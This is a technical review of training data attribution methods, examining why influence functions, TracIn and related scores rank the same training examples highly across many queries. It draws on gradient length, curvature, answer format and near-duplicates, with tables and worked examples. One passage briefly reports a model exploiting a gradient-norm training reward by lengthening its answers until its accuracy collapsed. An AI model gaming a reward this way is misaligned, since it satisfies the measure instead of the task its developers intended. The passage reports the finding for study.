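The study compared four methods: influence functions, TracIn, datamodels, and relative influence, a normalised score from Barshan and colleagues. One model sorted images into dogs and fish, using a pretrained image network with a few new layers on top. The other sorted text messages into spam and legitimate messages, using BERT embeddings and two further layers. Each explanation had 2, 5 or 10 training examples.

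Nematov and colleagues group the overlap measures under the name "distinguishability", a method's ability to give different explanations for different queries. An example's "popularity" is its appearance count divided by the number of queries. Their "active domain" is the distinct count, and their "explanation overlap" is the mean Jaccard overlap. The table gives their results for the image model. It leaves out TracIn, which they describe as having high overlap, like influence functions.

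| Method | Active domain (2, 5, 10 examples) | Mean Jaccard overlap (2, 5, 10 examples) |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.095, 0.059, 0.040 | 0.14, 0.14, 0.16 |
| Datamodels | 0.21, 0.10, 0.06 | 0.04, 0.06, 0.10 |
| Relative influence | 0.366, 0.22, 0.15 | 0.02, 0.03, 0.06 |

Nematov and colleagues probably calculated active domain by dividing the number of distinct examples by the total number of places across all explanations. Their description suggests dividing by the size of the training set, but then the values could not fall as explanations get longer, as the reported ones do, because a top-10 set contains everything in the top-2 set. If they divided by the number of places, influence functions with ten examples per explanation used about 40 different images for every 100 queries.

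The mean Jaccard overlap of 0.16 is far above chance, since random sets of ten would average about 0.005 even if the training set had only 1,000 images. At 0.16, two explanations share between two and three of their ten images. However, the overlap could be higher within a class than across classes. If half of the queries were dogs and half were fish, and the two classes never shared images, the mean overlap within a class would have to be about 0.32.

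The two training images that appeared most often in explanations from influence functions, datamodels and TracIn were ambiguous pictures that even a person would find hard to classify. Across the training set, images that appeared in many explanations usually had high loss.

Datamodels rely on retraining instead of gradients, and their attributed sets overlapped less than those of influence functions. But some training examples still appeared in far more sets than others, and ambiguous images again appeared most often. The overlap therefore can't all be an error of the gradient approximation, and some training examples probably do affect many predictions.

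Nematov and colleagues also tested whether lower overlap means better explanations. They relabelled text messages according to simple rules, such as that every message in French is spam, and checked that the model had learned each rule. For queries covered by a rule, they then measured the share of training examples in each explanation that the rule also covered. The share was 0.76 to 0.82 for influence functions and 0.70 to 0.79 for datamodels, but only 0.2 to 0.3 for relative influence, the method with the least overlap on images. They attribute the low share to the method's suppression of high-loss examples, since the messages affected by a rule, which are the evidence for it, tend to have high loss.

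The test somewhat favours repetition. A method that returned the same ten French messages for every French query would get a perfect score. But those messages would also be a reasonable answer, because the rule explains all of these predictions. Low overlap alone therefore doesn't show that a method works well.

### Language models

All of these counts come from image models or small classifiers. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have published the number of distinct training examples, the mean Jaccard overlap or a full set of appearance counts for attributions in a large language model.

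Several recent studies measure related properties rather than overlap between queries. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares the five nearest training examples that different methods find for the same query, so it measures overlap between methods. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) measures how well the gradients of whole datasets align. The grammar test that Sindlinger and colleagues used does not measure overlap either, because a method could pass it by returning the same ten good sentences for every query about the same construction.

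*Instance-Based Neural Dependency Parsing* (2021) reports appearance counts for a smaller language system, which identifies the grammatical links between words by comparing them with links in its training data. It compares internal representations of the links, not gradients. Across 25,148 queries, the paper counts how often each of 204,585 training links was among the ten nearest to the query. The average count is 1.2, but when the system compared links by dot product, a few training links appeared extremely often whatever the query.

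*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes et al., 2024), a study of mathematical reasoning, comes closest to an overlap count for a large model. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues used EK-FAC to score 5 million pretraining documents for two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They used only 80 queries per model because they could not hold many more query gradients in memory. Twenty of the queries asked for the slope of a line through two points.

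In the top-100 sets for these 20 queries, Ruis and colleagues looked for documents that showed how to calculate a slope, in code or as an equation. For the larger model, eight such documents appeared a total of 51 times, an average of more than six sets each. For the smaller one, 18 documents appeared 38 times. By chance, a given document would be in one top-100 set in 50,000. The documents recurred even though Ruis and colleagues had divided each document's score by the length of its gradient. But the larger model's 51 appearances fill under 3% of the 2,000 places, and nobody has reported how often the documents in the other places recur.

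Ruis and colleagues also correlated the full rows of the score matrix, each with 5 million scores, for each pair of queries. Many pairs from the same reasoning task had a clear positive correlation, while most pairs of factual questions had almost none. Correlation is only loosely related to overlap, because it can be high when millions of middling scores agree but the top-100 sets differ. A few documents with extreme scores can also produce a high correlation.

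Studies that already have the rankings could do a proper overlap count with little extra work. For example, Chang and colleagues' top-10 sets for 5,415 facts contain 54,150 entries. If those entries were drawn at random from their 365 million passages, only about four would be repeats, so a passage that appeared in even a handful of sets for unrelated facts would stand out as a hub.

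## Why examples with large gradients rank high for many queries

The gradient dot product of a query $q$ and a training example $z$ is the product of three numbers:

$$g_q\cdot g_z=\|g_q\|\,\|g_z\|\,\cos(g_q,g_z).$$

The cosine measures how closely the two gradients align, from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. The other two factors are the lengths of the gradients. Every score in a row of the score matrix has the same query, so the length of the query's gradient doesn't affect the ranking. But the length of a training example's gradient multiplies every score in that example's column, so doubling it doubles the example's score for every query.

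The influence function can also be written as a dot product. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) splits the inverse Hessian into two equal factors, $H^{-1/2}H^{-1/2}$, and applies one to each gradient. The score is then the dot product of $H^{-1/2}g_q$ and $H^{-1/2}g_z$, so it scales with the length of $H^{-1/2}g_z$.

### A calculation with three training examples

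Let the Hessian be the identity matrix, so that the influence function is the dot product of the two gradients. Two queries have gradients $(1, 0.2)$ and $(0.2, 1)$. Two typical training examples have gradients $a=(1,0)$ and $b=(0,1)$, and an outlier has gradient $o=(4,4)$.

| Training example | Length | Score, query 1 | Score, query 2 | Cosine, query 1 | Cosine, query 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
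| $a$ | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| $b$ | 1.00 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| $o$ | 5.66 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The first query aligns best with $a$ and the second with $b$, but the outlier ranks first for both. It scores 4.8, while the closest typical example scores 1. If the outlier's gradient had length 1, it would score 0.85 and come second in both rows.

Examples with long gradients tend to appear at both ends of the rankings, as the most helpful for some queries and the most harmful for others. The outlier, for example, scores −3.2 and comes last for a query with the gradient $(0.2,-1)$.

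Very little alignment is enough if the gradient is long. Hanawa and colleagues point out that example $j$ outranks example $i$ whenever

$$\|g_i\|<\|g_j\|\cos(g_q,g_j),$$

even if $i$ aligns perfectly with the query. An example with a gradient 100 times as long as the others only needs a cosine above 0.01.

In experiments on CIFAR-10, few training images had very long gradients, but influence functions and gradient dot products ranked only those images first, often regardless of class. Averaged over datasets of images, text and tables, the dot product ranked an example from the model's predicted class first for 70% of queries, and influence functions did so for 37%. The cosine, which ignores gradient length, did so for 99.6%, so the lengths must have caused most of the failures. A helpful example doesn't have to share the query's class, but showing a dog to justify the prediction "cat" will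 convince few users.

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) describes a simple check for this problem in reinforcement learning, where the training examples are a model's own attempts at a task. The check is a control that ranks the attempts by gradient length alone, without any query. If this control finds the right examples about as well as an attribution method does, the method's apparent precision comes from the size of the gradients.

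### What makes a gradient long

A softmax classifier turns its outputs into one probability per class. For the weights of its last layer, the gradient of an example's loss is

$$(p-y)\,f^{\top},$$

where $p$ contains the predicted probabilities, $y$ has a 1 for the example's label and 0 elsewhere, and $f$ contains the example's features. The length of this gradient is the length of the prediction error $p-y$ times the length of the features. With two classes, the error in each output is 1 minus the probability of the label, apart from the sign.

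| Probability of the label | Loss | Prediction error | Error relative to an example at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 4.605 | 0.99 | 99 |

A training example to whose label the model assigns a probability of 0.1 has 90 times the error of one whose label gets 0.99. If their feature vectors are equally long, its gradient is also 90 times as long. The error can't exceed 1, so all badly predicted examples have errors of similar size. The large ratios arise because the errors of well-predicted examples shrink towards zero. As a model fits most of its training data better, the gradients of the few examples it still gets wrong become larger relative to the rest.

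Many of those mistakes are mislabelled or atypical examples. If someone has labelled a picture of a cat as a dog, the correctly labelled cats train the model to give "dog" a low probability. In Barshan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the model gave the labels of the top five training images an average probability of 0.511, compared with 0.928 for the images that their normalised score selected. However, a wrong label produces a large gradient only while the model gives it a low probability. A large network may memorise the label, and then the example's loss and gradient become small.

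The prediction error affects the gradients of the other layers too, because by the chain rule every gradient is the derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs times the derivative of the outputs with respect to the parameters. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, prove that for a model with a single output and a common loss such as squared or logistic loss, an example with lower loss always has a smaller derivative with respect to the output. This usually holds with more classes too.

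For example, suppose a ten-class model gives an image's label a probability of 0.5 and gives the other 0.5 to one wrong class. The error vector has length 0.71. If the model gives another image's label 0.45 and spreads the remaining 0.55 evenly over the other nine classes, the loss is higher but the error vector is shorter, at 0.58. Confusion with one particular class therefore produces a longer gradient than general uncertainty. This may partly explain why Nematov and colleagues found ambiguous images in so many explanations.

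The features can also vary enough in length to distort a ranking. Hanawa and colleagues compared last-layer features directly, without gradients. The top-ranked training example belonged to the class the model predicted for 58% of queries when they used the dot product, compared with 89% when they used the cosine.

Gradient length belongs in the score because examples that the model predicts badly have more effect on its parameters. When Koh and Liang removed the prediction-error factor from the influence function of a logistic regression, many training images that should have had almost no influence got high scores. Ranking badly predicted examples high helps developers find faulty data, but the same few examples then take up the top places for many different queries.

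### How the inverse Hessian enlarges gradients

The inverse Hessian gives more weight to directions in which the loss is flat, so an example whose gradient points along them can rank high for many queries even if its gradient is no larger than those of other examples.

Suppose the calculation above has no outlier, and the curvature is 1 in the first direction and 0.01 in the second. For the query $(1,0.2)$, example $a$ still scores 1, but $b$ scores $0.2/0.01=20$. For the query $(0.2,1)$, $a$ scores 0.2 and $b$ scores 100. Example $b$ ranks first for both queries, although both training gradients have length 1 and the first query is almost parallel to $a$. Multiplying the gradients by $H^{-1/2}$ leaves the length of $a$ unchanged and increases that of $b$ to 10.

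Damping limits the effect. With 0.1 added to both curvatures, $b$ still ranks first for the first query, by 1.82 to 0.91. With 1 added, $a$ ranks first, by 0.50 to 0.20. Some of the differences in overlap between studies may therefore come from their choice of damping.

The inverse Hessian is more likely to enlarge the gradients of unusual examples than those of typical ones. The Gauss-Newton matrix is an average over the training set, so curvature is high in directions that affect the model's outputs for many examples and very low in a direction that matters for only one example in 50,000. In *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics*, Dawid, Huembeli and colleagues (2021) used influence functions on a small network that recognises phases of quantum matter. They explain that the gradients of representative examples align with the directions of high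 curvature, while those of outliers may point in one of the many nearly flat directions. Earlier studies they cite found that the number of strongly curved directions roughly equals the number of classes minus one. A ten-class model would have about nine, and the inverse Hessian would greatly enlarge any part of a gradient that lies outside them.

The enlarged gradient contributes to a query's score only if the query also has a component in the flat direction, but a small component is enough, like the 0.2 in the example. This could explain why influence functions did much worse than plain dot products in Hanawa and colleagues' test (37% compared with 70%).

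### Long passages and short answers

In language models, the length of a text also affects the size of its gradient. The loss of a passage is usually the sum of the losses of its tokens, so its gradient is the sum of the token gradients. The size of that sum grows with the square root of the number of tokens if the token gradients point in unrelated directions, and in proportion to the number of tokens if they all point the same way. A passage of 2,000 tokens would then have a gradient between 10 and 100 times as large as that of a 20-token passage, even if the model predicts both equally well.

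Chang and colleagues summed the token gradients in this way and found that dot products often retrieved long, irrelevant passages. On their 5,415 facts, only 1.5% of queries had a passage stating the fact among the top ten, compared with 39.3% after they scaled every gradient to length 1. Training on the passages retrieved by dot product raised the answer's probability by just 0.04%, so in this case large gradients didn't identify text with a large effect on the prediction either.

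Scaling doesn't entirely remove the advantage of repetitive text. In one of Chang and colleagues' queries, the model was asked which language "Présent" is in and wrongly answered "English". The third-ranked passage was a web page that repeated "Sorry, this entry is only available in" over and over, followed by names of languages. Chang and colleagues suspect that many loosely relevant statements in one passage can add up to a high similarity. Repetition lengthens the gradient, but it also raises the cosine, because what the repeated sentences' gradients have in common adds up faster than what differs between them.

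Some developers average the loss over the tokens instead, which reverses the bias. The unrelated parts of the token gradients partly cancel, and more of them cancel in a longer text. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *LESS* that fine-tuning examples with longer answers have smaller gradients. They used attribution scores to select 5% of about 270,000 examples for a given benchmark. For BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, the examples selected by dot product averaged 19 in length, compared with 101 for those selected by cosine and 105 for a random sample. A model trained on the dot product's selection scored 37.4 on BBH, slightly below the 38.9 of a model trained on random examples.

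The evidence from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, is less clear. The average length there was 11 with the dot product and 15 with the cosine. MMLU's answers are single letters, so short training examples may be the most useful.

The bias from averaging can be strong enough for a model to exploit. *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (2026) bases a training reward on the gradient norm of a model's own answers, multiplied by the square root of the number of tokens to correct for answer length. Without that correction, the answers kept getting longer, and a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell to nearly zero on two mathematics benchmarks, while a 7-billion-parameter model was less affected.

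Whether long or short texts recur across queries can therefore depend on how the developer defines the loss. Recent studies of language models often try to keep examples with large gradients from dominating. For example, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which traces grammatical knowledge to training sentences, normalises its influence scores for this reason.

### Examples the model has already learned

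The same formula gives low scores to examples that the model has learned well, even if the prediction depends on them. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the low-loss penalty. They demonstrated it with a classifier trained on 10,000 images of frogs and airplanes from CIFAR-10, plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled as airplanes. Without the zeros in the training data, the model classified new zeros almost at random. With them, it classified every new zero as an airplane. The 150 zeros are responsible for this change, so they should rank highest when the query is another zero.

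Hammoudeh and Lowd trained 30 such networks and tested influence functions, representer points, TracIn and TracInCP. No method consistently ranked zeros among the top five training examples, and influence functions ranked frogs highest. The zeros are easy to learn, and their loss was generally several orders of magnitude lower than the other images', so their gradients were small too.

The low scores may be correct as estimates of leave-one-out effects, since the other 149 zeros would make up for a missing one. But they mislead a user who wants to know where the model learned to call a zero an airplane.

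Summing scores over several checkpoints helps, because an example the model has now learned had a higher loss earlier. In the next table, the learned example has a cosine of 1 with the query, and the model learns the example and the query at the same rate. The outlier has a cosine of 0.5 with the query, and the model never learns it. All feature vectors have length 1 and all step sizes are equal, so each score is the product of the two errors and the cosine.

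| | Early checkpoint | Middle checkpoint | Final checkpoint | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on the query | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.001 | |
| Error on the learned example | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.001 | |
| Error on the outlier | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | |
| Score of the learned example | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.82 |
| Score of the outlier | 0.405 | 0.045 | 0.00045 | 0.45 |

At the final checkpoint, the outlier's score is 450 times that of the learned example. The learned example still ranks first when scores are summed over all three checkpoints, but nearly all of its total comes from the early one. If the developer had saved only the other two, the outlier would rank first, with a score of 0.045 compared with 0.010.

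In Hammoudeh and Lowd's experiment, the methods that track the model through training did much better than those that use only the final model, and TracInCP did best. It beat the original TracIn, which follows the actual training more closely but scores an example only around the steps that used it. The zeros' median loss varied by seven orders of magnitude within the third pass over the data, so nearly identical zeros could get very different scores depending on when in the pass they were used. TracInCP avoids this by evaluating all examples at the same checkpoints. But the outliers' gradients are large at every checkpoint, and even TracInCP did poorly overall.

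Language models show signs of the same problem, which Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) call saturation in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. If a model has already learned a fact before fine-tuning, the fine-tuning examples that state it give a gradient method little to detect. On real facts, all the attribution methods tested in the paper did worse than keyword search. On invented facts, which the model couldn't have learned beforehand, the methods were much more competitive. But the invented facts also came in several wordings, which makes keyword search harder, so less saturation may not be the reason for the improvement.

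Chang and colleagues found that the top ten passages were less likely to state a fact when it was very common in the training data. For the model's correct answer that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, the top passage was about an orchestra in Amsterdam. They suggest that the model learned such facts early, so the gradients for those facts had shrunk by the end of training. They attribute part of the drop to badly formed questions about common nouns.

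Scaling each passage's gradient to length 1 probably can't fix this. If the model already assigns high probability to the tokens that state the fact, those tokens contribute almost nothing to the passage's gradient, and scaling the whole gradient leaves their share unchanged.

### When gradient length matters less

A training example can also rank high for many queries without a long gradient. In *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four music generators on 30,000 ten-second segments, scored every segment for 480 generated pieces, and averaged each segment's standardised scores over the pieces. For every attribution method except TracIn, the rank correlation between this average and the segment's gradient length was at most 0.18 in absolute value.

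Length could still have mattered, because long gradients can lead to very low averages as well as very high ones, and the two would partly cancel in a rank correlation. A comparison between the dot product and the cosine is more convincing. Han and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in scores was common to all 480 pieces. In the smallest model, it was 10.6% for both methods. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version of InspireMusic, it was 40.3% for the dot product and 40.1% for the cosine, so removing the lengths hardly changed it. The segments all had the same duration, which probably made their gradients more similar in length than those of web passages.

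Correcting for curvature reduced the common part in every model. In the larger InspireMusic model, it fell from 40.3% to 13.4% with LoGra and to at most 4% with TRAK. The inverse Hessian enlarges rare directions but also shrinks those that many training examples share, and the second effect seems to have been stronger in these models. Summing over four checkpoints with TracIn instead raised the common part to 65.1%. Checkpoint sums may therefore give learned examples more credit but still rank the same examples highest for many queries.

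The segments with high average scores mostly had gradients that aligned with the average direction of the query gradients. For plain dot products, this follows almost directly from the definition. But average score and alignment were also correlated for the methods that correct for curvature, with rank correlations between 0.29 and 0.71. In these models, the recurring examples scored high more because of what the queries had in common than because of the size of the examples' own gradients.

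## Why similar queries share attributed examples

Even when every gradient has length 1, the same training examples can recur if the gradients of many queries point partly in the same direction.

### Splitting a query's gradient

A query's gradient of length 1 can be written as the sum of a common part and an individual part:

$$g_q=\sqrt{c}\,\mu+\sqrt{1-c}\,\eta_q.$$

Here $\mu$ is the direction that the queries share, $\eta_q$ is a direction specific to this query, and both have length 1. The number $c$ is the common part's share of the squared length. If the individual directions have nothing to do with one another, $c$ is also the average cosine between two queries. The score of a training example splits in the same way:

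$$g_q\cdot g_z=\sqrt{c}\,(\mu\cdot g_z)+\sqrt{1-c}\,(\eta_q\cdot g_z).$$

The first term is the same for every query.

For example, suppose two queries have gradients $(0.6,0.8,0,0)$ and $(0.6,0,0.8,0)$. The first coordinate is their common direction, and $c=0.36$. Training example $s$, with gradient $(0.8,0,0,0.6)$, matches only the common part. Examples $a$ and $b$, with gradients $(0,0.5,0,0.87)$ and $(0,0,0.5,0.87)$, match only the individual parts of the first and second query, respectively.

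| Training example | Common term, both queries | Individual term, query 1 | Individual term, query 2 | Score, query 1 | Score, query 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ | 0.48 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| $a$ | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| $b$ | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |

All the gradients have length 1. Although each query's individual part is larger than its common part, $s$ ranks first for both queries because $a$ and $b$ match the individual parts only moderately well. To outrank $s$ for query 1, $a$ would need a cosine above 0.6 with that query's individual direction. Few training examples are likely to match a query's specific content that closely, while many may share its general direction.

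Whether $s$ is a good explanation depends on what the common direction represents. The model may well have learned from $s$ if the direction represents a method it needs for both queries. But if the direction only represents a tendency to answer with a single letter, $s$ may have influenced both predictions without explaining why the model chose those particular letters.

### Answer format

Format and content are usually correlated in real data. Many tests of factual knowledge are multiple choice, for instance, so aligned gradients could reflect the format or the content. Kim and colleagues separated the two by rewriting the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats. The benchmarks test general knowledge (TriviaQA), reading comprehension (SQuAD), school mathematics (GSM8K), science (ARC-Challenge) and predicting the output of code (CRUXEval). The formats fall into three classes: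 binary judgements (True/False, Yes/No), a choice of four options (A–D, 1–4, W–Z, a–d), and JSON, a notation for structured data.

This gave 35 datasets. For 64 examples from each, Kim and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss on the answer. They left out the parameters for individual tokens, so that two datasets couldn't align merely because their answers contained the same letters. They then averaged the cosine over all pairs of examples from two datasets and corrected for the individual parts. If $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the average cosines within datasets $A$ and $B$, the average cosine between the datasets is

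$$\sqrt{c_Ac_B}\,\cos(\mu_A,\mu_B).$$

Dividing the measured average by $\sqrt{c_Ac_B}$ gives the cosine between the two common directions. For example, if $c_A=c_B=0.1$, a measured average of 0.04 gives a corrected cosine of 0.4.

Across eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, the corrected cosine was near 0.4 for different benchmarks in the same format class. It was near 0 for the same benchmark in different format classes, about the same as for datasets that shared neither task nor format class. Format also mattered more than task at every training stage Kim and colleagues checked, from early pretraining to the finished assistant.

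They also examined the fine-tuning examples that Xia and colleagues had selected with LESS for the benchmarks MMLU, BBH and TydiQA, which has questions in several languages. Each selection contained more examples in the benchmark's answer format than a random sample would. The last column of the table is the product of the previous two.

| Benchmark | Its answer format | Share of all candidates | Over-representation | Share of selection (calculated) |
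|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Letter of an option | 0.9% | 3.7 times | about 3% |
| BBH | Step-by-step reasoning | 3.2% | 2.4 times | about 8% |
| TydiQA | Short answer | 25.1% | 1.9 times | about 48% |

Even for MMLU, only about 3% of the selected examples had a letter as the answer, because few of the candidates did. Long answers fell to 0.2 times their usual share, or about 14% of the selection, so most of the selected examples must have had some other kind of short answer. For BBH, the over-representation of step-by-step reasoning depends on how one recognises it. The automatic classifier found it in only 6% of the examples from a source that consists of such reasoning. Counting that whole source lowers the figure from 2.4 to 1.7.

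The experiment covers five English question-answering benchmarks and only one structured format, and Kim and colleagues chose the classes themselves. It also uses fine-tuning examples with short answers, so the result may not extend to pretraining documents. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that training data in the right format often improves benchmark scores. A method that ranks such data highly may therefore measure its influence correctly, even if a user wrongly concludes that the data taught the model the subject.

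These cosines also don't directly measure overlap between top-k sets. The correction removes the parts of the gradients specific to individual examples, but an actual ranking includes them. An average over 4,096 pairs of examples can also hide a few pairs that match closely in content, which are the ones a top-k set should contain. Format is therefore a likely but unproven cause of overlap.

### Shared procedures

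Ruis and colleagues found that some pretraining documents recurred across their slope questions. The model's responses to these questions all state the same formula, insert two points and simplify. Ruis and colleagues scored each response as a whole, so the queries' gradients would have had a large common part whether the model was applying a procedure or repeating a layout.

To tell these apart, they added control queries that looked similar but required no reasoning, such as one that states the slope of a line and then asks for it. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the document scores for pairs of slope questions had an average correlation of 0.32. The correlation was only 0.05 between slope questions and the matching controls, and 0.06 between pairs of factual questions.

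Ruis and colleagues also found the highest correlation between a query of a given type and a query of any other type, then counted how many pairs within the given type had a higher correlation.

| Type of query | Model | Pairs above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 35 billion parameters | 138 of 190 |
| Slopes | 7 billion | 120 of 190 |
| Two-step arithmetic | 7 billion | 84 of 190 |
| Linear equations | 35 billion | 34 of 190 |
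| Factual questions | 7 billion | 5 of 780 |
| Factual questions | 35 billion | 0 of 780 |

The study concludes that superficial similarities explain most of the correlation for linear equations, which the larger model also solved less reliably than slopes. Layout seems to matter for the other types of question too. In the larger model, two slope responses that differed only in their numbers had a correlation of 0.89. In the smaller model, two responses with the same answer but different line breaks had a correlation of 0.55. The highest correlation between factual questions, 0.63, was between one asking for the chemical symbol for gold and one asking what a housefly's larva is called. These questions have little in common except that the model answered each in one short sentence with a term in quotation marks.

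The top-ranked documents for factual questions were more specific. In the smaller model, the answer appeared in the top 500 documents for 55% of factual questions and 7.4% of reasoning questions. In the larger model, it appeared for 30% of factual questions and no reasoning questions. We would expect this if overlap partly reflects what the model learned, because a document that shows how to calculate a slope can help with every slope question, while a document about the height of Mount Everest doesn't help with a question about the symbol for gold.

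Low agreement between the two models complicates this interpretation. Ruis and colleagues asked both models 36 of the same questions, and the models' scores for each question had an average correlation of 0.02. Both models learned from the same data, so one might expect more agreement if documents rank highly because they teach a procedure. Ruis and colleagues connect the disagreement with earlier evidence that larger models rely on more abstractly related text, but noise in the scores could also contribute.

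Their method may also overstate how much the queries share. It covers only the feed-forward layers and treats the attention layers, which move information between tokens, as fixed. The numbers in a question hardly affected the correlations, and Ruis and colleagues suggest that the attention layers may determine them. If so, leaving out those layers removes much of what distinguishes one slope question from another.

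Factual queries can also share a direction. Chang and colleagues found that some influential passages strengthen the model's priors about relation types, or about common names and entities, without stating the fact in question. For example, a passage that makes the model more likely to answer birthplace questions with a large city could rank highly for queries about many people born in different places.

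### Late layers and cancellation

The size of the common part also depends on which parameters the attribution method uses. In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) measured the average cosine between the gradients of two test examples in each layer of a small convolutional network that sorts news articles into four topics. They also removed the training examples that TracIn scored highest, retrained the network and measured the change in its output for the correct class. Removing helpful examples should lower this output, and removing harmful ones should raise it. In the table, the length of the common part is the square root of the average cosine.

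| Layer | Average cosine | Length of common part (calculated) | Change after removing helpful examples | Change after removing harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.035 | 0.19 | −0.077 | +0.045 |
| Second | 0.075 | 0.27 | −0.075 | +0.022 |
| Third | 0.21 | 0.46 | +0.012 | +0.006 |
| Last | 0.23 | 0.48 | −0.016 | −0.032 |

In the last layer, the part of the gradient that examples share is about half as long as the whole gradient, and removing the supposedly harmful examples made the predictions worse. Yeh and colleagues explain that late layers contain "shared logic", which the network uses for many inputs, while early layers respond to what is unique about each input.

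The formula for the last layer's gradient, $(p-y)f^{\top}$, helps explain the high cosines. The cosine between two such gradients is the cosine between the prediction errors, $p-y$, times the cosine between the features, $f$. With two classes, the errors can only point in the same direction or in opposite directions. So anything specific to a query must come from its features, and a classifier learns to give members of the same class similar features.

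Yeh and colleagues also describe a cancellation effect. If a model adds a constant $b$ to all its predictions and $b$ starts at its best value, the training examples that push $b$ up cancel those that push it down, so $b$ never changes and contributes nothing to what the model learned. But each example still has a gradient for $b$, and the score of every training example for every query includes the product of their gradients for $b$.

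The news classifier had 102 constants of this kind among its 21,222 parameters, not counting the word embeddings (the vectors that represent words). Their gradients summed over training were slightly larger than those of all the other weights combined, although the constants moved only about a sixth as far. Leaving the constants out of TracIn nearly doubled the effect of removing helpful examples, from −0.036 to −0.065.

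Yeh and colleagues therefore recommend computing TracIn on the word embeddings. Only words that occur in both the training example and the query contribute to the score, and a word's gradient still depends on its context because it passes through all the later layers. On a BERT model that detects toxic comments, removing the helpful examples selected by this method changed the output by −0.100, compared with −0.013 for those selected using the last layer. Removing the top 10 examples selected using word embeddings had more effect than removing the top 100 selected using the last layer.

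One of their examples shows that a training example can recur even when the queries share very little. The same training sentence counted against the correct "toxic" label for two test comments. The word "lazy" contributed 7.6 of the total score of 9.2 for one comment, and "end" contributed 3.12 of 3.45 for the other. A long document with many topics could presumably enter many top-k sets this way, each time because of a different passage.

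But using the first layer is not always best. Yeh and colleagues limit their claim about the last layer to classifiers in which training changed the whole network. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (Vitel and Chhabra, 2025) tested four language models with up to 7 billion parameters on eight classification tasks with deliberately mislabelled data. Vitel and Chhabra removed the 30% of training examples with the lowest scores and retrained the models. The amount of cancellation in a layer hardly predicted how much its scores helped. Early and middle attention layers usually worked best in the larger models, and the last layer was usually the worst.

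But the last layer performed much better when Vitel and Chhabra combined the scores by voting instead of averaging over queries. They ranked the training examples for each query and counted votes for the lowest-ranked ones. On Mistral 7B, this moved last-layer TracIn from twelfth place to joint first among the combinations of layer and method. So the last layer does contain useful information, which averaging can hide. But voting only helps to find training examples that are bad for many queries, and cannot make the explanation of a single prediction more specific.

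Using only the last layer to attribute a single prediction takes less computation, but probably makes its attributed examples overlap more with those of other predictions. When using every layer of a large language model takes too much computation, the middle layers may be a better choice than the last, though it is unknown how much overlap this would avoid.

### Near-duplicates

Near-duplicates in the training data have almost the same gradient, so they tend to appear in the same top-k sets. A gradient dot product method such as TracInCP gives every copy full credit, but an influence function can split the credit among them. If $m$ identical examples are the only source of curvature in some direction, the curvature there is proportional to $m$, so the inverse Hessian divides each copy's score by $m$. Heavy damping weakens this effect.

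Meeus, Shilov and colleagues measured the splitting by retraining in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025). They fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter language model 1,000 times, each time on a random half of 1,500 question-answer pairs. The data contained 1,000 unique records and 100 groups of five near-duplicates, whose answers differed by one or two tokens. For each record, they measured how much training on it lowered the loss on that record.

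| | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a record on itself | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| Largest effect divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |
| Similarity of the model's answer to the true one (BLEU, from 0 to 1) | 0.07 | 0.36 |

A record with near-duplicates had about a third as much effect on itself as a unique record did. Splitting the effect equally among the copies would give a figure close to this, since on average two of the other four copies were also in the training half. Yet the model reproduced the answers in duplicated records much more accurately than those in unique records.

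This also happens in ordinary data. Meeus and colleagues trained 1,000 image classifiers on random subsets of 20,000 CIFAR-10 images. For one image, they found that a near-duplicate affected the prediction about as much as the image itself did (0.6681 and 0.6680). Park and colleagues changed how TRAK combines several models, partly to handle duplicated examples better.

Near-duplicates also distort measures of overlap, which treat each copy as a different example. Suppose the training data contains 20 near-copies of one passage, and which five appear in a query's top-5 set depends on tiny differences that are effectively random. Two such sets would share only 1.25 examples on average, even though all their examples are practically the same text. Anyone measuring overlap in web data should therefore group near-duplicates before counting.

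### Hubness

Some overlap might arise because gradients have so many dimensions. In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) showed that high-dimensional data commonly contains hubs, points that are among the nearest neighbours of very many other points. They call this hubness. In one experiment, they drew 10,000 random points from a normal distribution and counted how often each point was among the five nearest neighbours of another. The average count is five in any number of dimensions, but the skewness of the counts rose from 0.1 in 3 dimensions to 2.1 in 20 and 19.2 in 100, where some points appeared in hundreds of lists.

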